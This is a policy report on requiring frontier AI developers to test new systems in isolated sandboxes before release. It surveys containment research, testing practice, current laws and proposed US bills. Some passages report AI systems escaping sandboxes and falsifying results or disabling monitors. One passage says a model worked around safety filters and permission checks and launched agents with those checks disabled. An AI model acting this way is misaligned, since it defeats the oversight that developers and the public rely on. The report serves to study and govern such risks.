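# Requiring all major AI developers to test new systems in isolation before release: feasibility, enforcement and precedents

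## What would it mean to require sandboxed testing before release?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier developers already test new models before selling access, but each mostly chooses its own tests and judges its own results. A testing mandate would replace that discretion with a binding rule that every new system undergo rigorous tests in a sandbox before release. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the system can reach, such as the internet, other machines or real accounts. The tests would check whether the system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it behaves as its developer intends, while the developer can still hold it back. After an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its weights (the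 numbers that make up the trained model) and use them to run or alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Release here means making a system available to people outside the company that built it, whether through a public launch or to a few vetted customers. The definition must exclude giving a copy to outside testers, or the rule would forbid the testing it requires. A mandate tied to release would not cover internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a system it has not released. This gap is larger than it may seem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats internal use as a separate risk, because developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate parts of AI research, and because weak internal controls have already let some models escape their sandboxes and reach the open internet.

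A mandate should also require developers to test the whole candidate system, meaning the model together with the tools and safeguards they propose to release with it. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test of the weights alone would give the same result for both, although they pose different risks to the public.

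### The other meaning of "sandbox"

In European law, a regulatory "sandbox" is a scheme that lets firms try products under a regulator's supervision with relaxed rules, rather than an isolated test environment. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the concept to British financial-technology regulation in 2016. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires member states to ensure that their authorities set up at least one for AI, which firms can join voluntarily. Spain's opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk AI systems.

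The Act's definition even allows testing in real-world conditions, which is close to the opposite of isolation. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes regulatory from technical sandboxes by the kind of boundary each has and the evidence it produces. A regulatory sandbox has a legal and procedural boundary and produces approvals, plans and reports, but by itself it cannot validate anything technically. A technical sandbox needs ways to isolate and monitor the system, intervene, and preserve the evidence. A firm could go through a regulatory sandbox without isolating anything, and most sandboxed testing by frontier developers takes place outside any regulatory sandbox.

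### Where the idea came from

The idea of isolating AI systems is older than the systems it now applies to. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical machine that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that controlling even such a limited machine raised considerable difficulties.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives confinement a more modest role, letting researchers test a system while they work on more lasting ways to make it safe. The paper argues that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to falsify its results, disable the monitoring or plant copies of itself elsewhere, so confinement has to protect the test as well as the outside world. It therefore considers disconnecting the machine from the internet insufficient, because the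 test, the monitoring and the hardware would all remain open to tampering.

They also graded containment by its cost. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is convenient but unlikely to hold a superintelligent system. Heavy containment includes measures such as restricting the system to a few yes-or-no answers. They thought researchers in a competitive field would not adopt heavy containment because anyone who did would fall behind, which is an early form of the argument for a rule that applies to everyone. They hoped responsible researchers would accept something in between, with costs of the same order of magnitude as uncontained work.

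Governments took up testing at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies and laboratories as participants. They backed testing the next generation of models both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests, while governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place and planned to share results and work towards common standards. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but took no part in the testing agreement. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose role was narrow by design. According to the government, quoted in Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the institute would not designate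 any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. The testing plan agreed at Bletchley therefore did not include blocking power, an authority's legal power to stop or reverse a release.

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement for wide deployment, because its own safety policy, like each of its competitors', depended on the decisions of a single private firm. It proposed a fast automated screen that would err on the side of raising alarms, followed by slower, expert-led tests of whatever it flagged. It also conceded that it was not impartial, because it sold proprietary models.

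### One candidate system, from training to release

A mandate would largely formalise what developers now do voluntarily. Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models, describe this testing in enough detail to follow.

Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training, then bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend across earlier versions. The weights have to stop changing at some point, because further training can alter the model's behaviour and a test result applies only to the version tested. Testers also want a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for a user who got past them.

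Many of the systems to be isolated are agents. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The testing software in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* keeps the model outside the sandbox and runs its commands inside. The sandbox therefore contains the commands and their effects, but the model's weights are elsewhere and need separate protection.

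Testers add overlapping layers of protection around that arrangement, so that a system that finds a flaw in one still faces the next. They use separate machines, or at least a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so that a program that misbehaves does not reach real files. They cut or filter the network connection. If a task needs a network, they simulate one; UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation gives the example of creating network hosts for a cybersecurity test. They log what the system does, and they can add tripwires that halt a run if something unexpected happens. They also limit which staff deal with the system. Babcock and colleagues wanted those few people screened and trained, because a persuasive system might talk someone into letting it out, an employee might release it on principle, and a valuable prototype would attract spies.

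How strict the isolation should be depends on the test. UK AISI classifies the options by which tools the model gets, how well the host machine is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. When it published the toolkit, the institute was mainly worried about an agent damaging infrastructure by accident, though it also runs tests in which the model's task is to escape. Nearly all of this is light containment on the 2017 scale, and there is real doubt about whether it holds against the newest models.

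Inside the sandbox, testers measure dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, guiding a novice towards a known weapon or doing AI research unaided. They also watch for dangerous behaviour that nobody has asked for, such as deceiving users, ignoring explicit limits or evading a monitor. Anthropic compares the ability results with thresholds it wrote down beforehand. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel one.

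A model that crosses a threshold may still be fit to release, because safeguards may keep ordinary users from using the ability in question. Testers therefore try to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it or the filters around it into giving help that it should refuse. Anthropic's staff and outside testers both attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

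Someone then has to document all this so that others can check it. Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R): the system under test, the environment around it, the boundary, the inputs that the tester controls, the monitoring, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the residual risk. The last two matter a great deal for a release decision, because a clean result is weak evidence if the tester has not recorded which version ran or has not stated which conditions went untested.

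After testing, a developer can choose a limited release instead of releasing a system to everyone or to no one. Early in 2026 Anthropic found that a model named Claude Mythos Preview could, on its own, discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. As far as the company's account shows, no outside body had required this, and the company noted that its own safety policy hadn't either. Internal use can also begin well before release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first such review the company had arranged. The system card followed in April. A mandate that applied only at release would not have covered internal use in the weeks between.

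Monitoring continues once people are using the system, partly because some behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitoring found that in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launched other agents with those checks disabled. A test of a few thousand runs could easily miss behaviour that rare. Developers of open-weight models can do little of this monitoring, since they cannot watch copies running on other people's machines.

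### Who runs the tests

Most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 took place inside Anthropic. A developer knows its system best and can start testing earliest, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. The alternative is an evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests its systems or reviews its tests. Some evaluators are private, such as METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves. Others are government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI agreed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then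 completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers were supplying versions with reduced safeguards. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that the tests would take place in classified environments. Only a government can offer these, and they matter most for testing related to weapons, where the knowledge needed to write a good test may be secret.

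Independent evaluators need enough access to test a developer's internal safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders have typically queried a model through an external interface, which tells them little about how the developer confines and monitors it internally. They recommend "embedded" assessments, in which evaluators have access like an employee's. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and an evaluator who depends on consent cannot examine a developer that refuses.

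### Four ways to bind more than one developer

The reason for a common rule is that some developers may not test voluntarily. Suppose one developer tests thoroughly, finds that its system can break into hospital networks, and holds it back. A month later, a rival releases an equally capable system without testing it. The first developer's caution has not made the hospitals any safer, and they are at risk even if they were never customers of either firm. The careful developer has also paid for the tests and lost a month's head start. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it alarming that the world was moving towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

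Companies could make a pact among themselves. They know their own systems and could probably agree on tests faster than a legislature could. But a pact binds only the companies that join, and they can leave. An agreement among rivals about when to sell may also violate competition law.

A single country could pass a law, which would bind developers without their consent and could include penalties and the power to block releases. If the law applied only to companies based in the country, it would not cover foreign developers. If it applied to every system sold there, it would cover foreign sellers too, but it would still do little to control open-weight models that people download from abroad.

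Countries with such laws could accept each other's tests or certificates, an arrangement called mutual recognition, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market. But developers may then take their systems to the most lenient tester. Marcelin raises this worry about the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where firms might pick the least stringent national scheme even though all the schemes fall under one legal system and one set of rules.

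Governments could instead sign a treaty committing each of them to require the tests at home and perhaps to let foreign inspectors check. A treaty could cover the most developers, including those in countries that distrust one another, but would probably take the longest to negotiate. Countries would still need national laws to carry it out, and a government that wanted its companies to win could enforce those laws loosely.

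## What testing is already required, and is it done?

As of December 2026, neither China, the European Union nor the United States requires a frontier developer to pass an independent test of dangerous abilities before release. China comes closest in form. Companies there must assess public AI services and file them with the regulator, although much of the assessment concerns content. The EU requires developers to evaluate the largest models but leaves much of the choice of tests to them. The United States has no federal mandate, only laws in three states and several voluntary arrangements between the federal government and a few companies.

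The table runs roughly from the most binding instrument to the least.

| Instrument | Covers | Testing | Who tests | If the developer or the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Services open to the public | Security assessment and filing before public release | The provider, which files with the regulator | An unfiled service breaks the rules |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, or smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | The developer; also outsiders under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | The European Commission can seek restriction or recall |
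| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Risk assessment under a published safety framework | The developer | No shutdown duty |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Risk assessment; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | Civil penalties |
| CAISI agreements | Five companies | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, before and after release | The US government | No disclosed consequence |
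| June 2026 executive order | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days' access before release to partners | The US government | None; the order authorises no licensing |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Monitoring during training and deployment | The company, then an outside auditor | The company should fix the problem |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Risk assessment against the company's own thresholds | Mostly the company | The company promises to hold the model back |

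### China and the European Union

Under the main duty in China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, the provider of any service with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). In practice, this covers generative AI services open to the public. Because the duty depends on a service's potential influence on the public, it can cover a modest chatbot but not a much more capable model that a company uses only internally.

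Carvao links the Chinese system closely to information control, content restrictions and state supervision. A completed filing is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked whether the model can break into networks or help make a weapon. Still, the system is a working example of a government requiring developers to assess a product and complete a filing before launch, which the United States has so far avoided.

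The EU AI Act sets developers' duties mainly by how much computation they used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations must document them and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, or if the EU's AI Office designates a smaller model, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. Under Article 55, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer may do all of this in-house.

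A separate Code of Practice fills in the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find adequate experts. According to CSIS, even this reduced version was hotly debated. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, while researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The similarity exception could cover many models, since developers often release a new model as an update of the last.

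Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before a release, and a recall would come too late for an open-weight model.

### Three American states

Governors signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. SB 53 probably applies from January 2026, because California statutes ordinarily take effect on the first of January after signing, although CSIS gives the date as January 2027.

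The California and New York laws are similar. Both require a developer to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of its models and take measures to reduce them, particularly the risk of a catastrophe. Both define a catastrophe by a high number of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer also has to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

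Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws still require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, but a developer that did not use one can comply by saying so.

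Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS used, listed only three models above that compute threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. No model from Anthropic or Google was on the list, although Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the White House the month before. These are outside estimates and could be wrong in either direction, but if they are even roughly right, the laws don't cover some of the models that most need testing. The EU's lower threshold would have covered around fifteen more models.

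Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with its AI safety law every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

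A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law requires, but does not test a candidate system. With yearly audits, the check could come many months after a model's release. An auditor could also find that a company had faithfully followed a weak safety framework.

None of the three laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down. That idea lost support after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill containing it. The laws also may not last. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them.

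### Federal testing by consent

The federal government tests frontier models before release, with the developers' permission. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to agree. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, their agreements date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies. Meta has no announced agreement.

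The tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from May 2026. Specialists from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. CAISI can also assess a model after its release. The government has not disclosed the terms of the agreements or any controls it would impose on a model that did badly. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". Anthropic and OpenAI have made such improvements, patching vulnerabilities uncovered in their earlier work with CAISI, according to Carvao. That is useful, but it shows only how the arrangement works with developers who want to fix their models. Nobody outside government can tell what would happen if a company disagreed with CAISI's findings and released its model anyway.

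CAISI has also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine public benchmarks and one of its own. It can do this without any agreement once a model is available, but that is too late to affect the release.

After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a possible order under which future models with major security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed is much weaker. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that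 threshold. Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

The wording leaves a good deal of room. "Up to" 30 days sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period also runs until the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government select together, rather than until its public launch. The order covers only cyber abilities, which leaves out biological weapons and a model's own tendency to deceive or escape control. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. (Ten days later the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models anyway, using export controls.)

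The framework was due by the start of August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not published it by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Besides limiting accountability, the secrecy makes it harder for developers to decide whether to bear the cost of testing, because they need to know whether their rivals are testing too and cannot learn that from the unpublished framework.

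### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

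The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It allows that laws or regulations might follow, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The text originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor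 model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release several models in 2027 before its audit is finished.

It is also unclear what the auditors will assess. According to Mascellino, they assess whether a company's controls are working, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Neither task determines whether a particular model is safe to release, and a model can work as intended and still be able to help someone make a weapon. Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

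The Accord does have one advantage over a rule tied to release. Its controls are meant to start during training, so they could catch a problem before internal use begins. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but have no announced testing agreement. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have done both.

### Does any of this require a sandbox?

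Hardly any of this testing requires the model to be isolated. The executive order does not require isolation. It provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders while the government has access to a model, but these conditions are meant to protect the developer's property. CAISI's classified test environments are probably well separated from the public internet, but their purpose is secrecy, and CAISI has announced no standard for containing the model under test.

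The Accord is more relevant because its signatories promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino links this wording to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. However, the Accord leaves each company to decide how to keep that promise.

Nearly all the state, European and industry frameworks that CSIS compared require security measures, such as protecting model weights and systems against unauthorised access. These measures are mainly meant to keep intruders out, not to contain the model as a sandbox must. The EU's Code goes a little further by listing sandboxes around models among its defences against insider threats, which include a model copying itself out, but it does not make isolation a condition of a valid test. A testing mandate like the one described in the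 previous section would therefore have to add an isolation requirement to nearly every instrument in the table.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Much of the American system depends on companies' consent, so it matters whether they keep their promises. The broadest pledge so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS counts 20 signatories. They promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risks and publish a safety framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That last promise is stricter than anything CSIS reports in the three state laws, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

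The companies have largely followed through in their written policies. A 2025 study from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by CSIS, compared several companies' published frameworks with the safety and security measures in the EU's Code and found a great deal of agreement.

Assessments of what companies actually do are less favourable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on how well they keep the Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its 2025 AI Safety Index that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

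Both organisations want stricter rules, and letter grades depend on how the grader weights the criteria. The count of three companies in seven is harder to dismiss, because it rests on whether a company reported a certain kind of test. Some of the other four may have run such tests without reporting them, and an outsider could not tell. The figures also date from 2025, before most of the arrangements described above, and practice may have improved since.

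Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model in 2025 without publishing a report on its testing at the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, describing it as experimental. About three weeks later it published the first model card for it, a short document on the model and its testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

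People were using the models before they could read the test results, though none of these cases proves that a company skipped its tests. Google and OpenAI could both justify the delay by their choice of terms. A mandate that let developers decide what counts as a release, or which of their models are frontier models, would allow the same justifications.

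## Which testing mandates have been proposed, and where do they differ?

In 2026 American proposals went beyond making developers publish their own test results. OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. By early December there were also three bills that would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. Nearly all the proposals would have someone other than the developer examine the most capable models. They differ over whether the examination must happen before release and what follows if the results are bad.

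In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the oldest of the current bills, which would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

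Two more proposals appeared at the start of December: the MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these two with the revised FRONTIER Act and consider SAFE the strongest. Of the three, only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

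| Proposal | Covers | When outside testing happens | Who tests | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ training operations, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Regularly, alongside risk reports due at least every six months | The developer; an independent evaluator reviews its work | A set of options |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The "most capable" models | Before public release | CAISI | None |
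| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Before release | Department of Energy | Only against developers that do not take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 10²⁶ operations; outside assessment only for the largest spenders | Continuously | Licensed private evaluators | Temporary emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Private evaluators | No release without approval |
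| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary can block |

### Who the rules would cover

Anthropic (2026) would apply its rules only to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the EU's threshold for its stricter duties. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

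The spending condition closes a gap in the House bills. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes three tiers in the July FRONTIER Act. Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new one. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must have a licensed evaluator assess it continuously. Because the upper two tiers both require revenue, a company that spends billions but has no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. An essay on the earlier draft, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's well-funded company, Safe Superintelligence,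 which has no revenue.

According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, an auditor for a developer in the "large" tier would certify only that the company follows its chosen framework. Only developers in the "very large" tier would have an outsider judge whether their safety practices are adequate. A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore release a highly dangerous model without an outside judgment of its safety practices.

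A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like California's and New York's, also probably misses some of the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall and suggests adding a threshold based on abilities. That would be a better measure in principle, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether it crosses the threshold.

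The proposals also cover different dangers. The four in Anthropic's proposal are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. OpenAI's list and the FRONTIER Act's also include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Who would test, and when

Anthropic's framework proposes something looser than an official test of each model before launch. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the impression of such a test by describing the plan as a testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail.

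Under the framework, the developer tests its own models for the four risks and publishes a summary. It must publish a system card when it generally releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it must also publish a risk report on its models as a whole. An independent evaluator then reviews the latest risk report, with access to the unredacted text and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator publishes its opinion, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

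This sequence does not require the evaluator to finish, or even start, a review before a particular model goes on sale. A developer could publish a risk report in January and release a much stronger model in February, and the evaluator's next scheduled review might not come until July. The duty to publish a system card covers only "general access", so it would not apply to a limited release. Under these rules, Anthropic could have given Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in April without publishing a system card, though it did publish one.

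There is a reasonable case for the looser design. Anthropic points out that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and a rule that made every release wait for them would immediately face that shortage. A reviewer of the whole company can also ask about unreleased models. But such a review is closer to an inspection of the company than to a test of each candidate system.

OpenAI's blueprint is closer to a strict testing mandate. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine the models' abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. The rules would specify how much a model could change before it needed another evaluation, so that minor updates would not restart the process. Private auditors would separately check each year that companies were following the rules.

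Khan questions the need for private auditors. Governments typically certify private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Officials could probably start sooner than private auditors and would not be working for the company they were assessing. Khan concedes that the number of systems to examine could grow as developers release more versions. The SAFE draft would embed public evaluators in the companies, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on private ones.

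Private evaluation also lets developers pick a lenient tester. To prevent this "evaluator shopping", Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but the draft bill the company circulated in Congress in October 2026 omitted such measures. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

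In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the industry, and Anthropic's framework mentions a common industry fund for evaluators. An evaluator paid from such a fund would not lose its income by displeasing one developer. But it would still depend on the industry as a whole, so it might hesitate to write standards that all the companies disliked.

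Any tester would need reliable measures, but Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods with the companies. Khan worries that a neutral law could then enforce standards largely written by the companies it regulates, and suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

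### Who could stop a release

Under OpenAI's proposal, only the developer could block a release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) The developer would also remain legally liable for severe harm. Publicity and liability are weak protection against a catastrophe such as an epidemic, which a court cannot undo by awarding damages, though they might be enough for most products. Khan does see a legitimate reason for the design, because it avoids having a single government censor decide whether a company can release a system.

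Anthropic supports giving the government power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but its framework only lists possible ways to do so. A government agency would look for four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

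The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it had corrected the violation, or restrict a model already in use. The bar would often come too late for the model that caused the concern, and Anthropic would allow restrictions on existing models only in emergencies. Anthropic also offers limits on the agency that lawmakers could adopt. One would require the agency to go to court. Another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it could do nothing about a danger that its experts saw but the developer and the evaluator had both missed.

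Anthropic's October draft includes some of the more restrictive options on that list. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm that leaving the model available might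 do.

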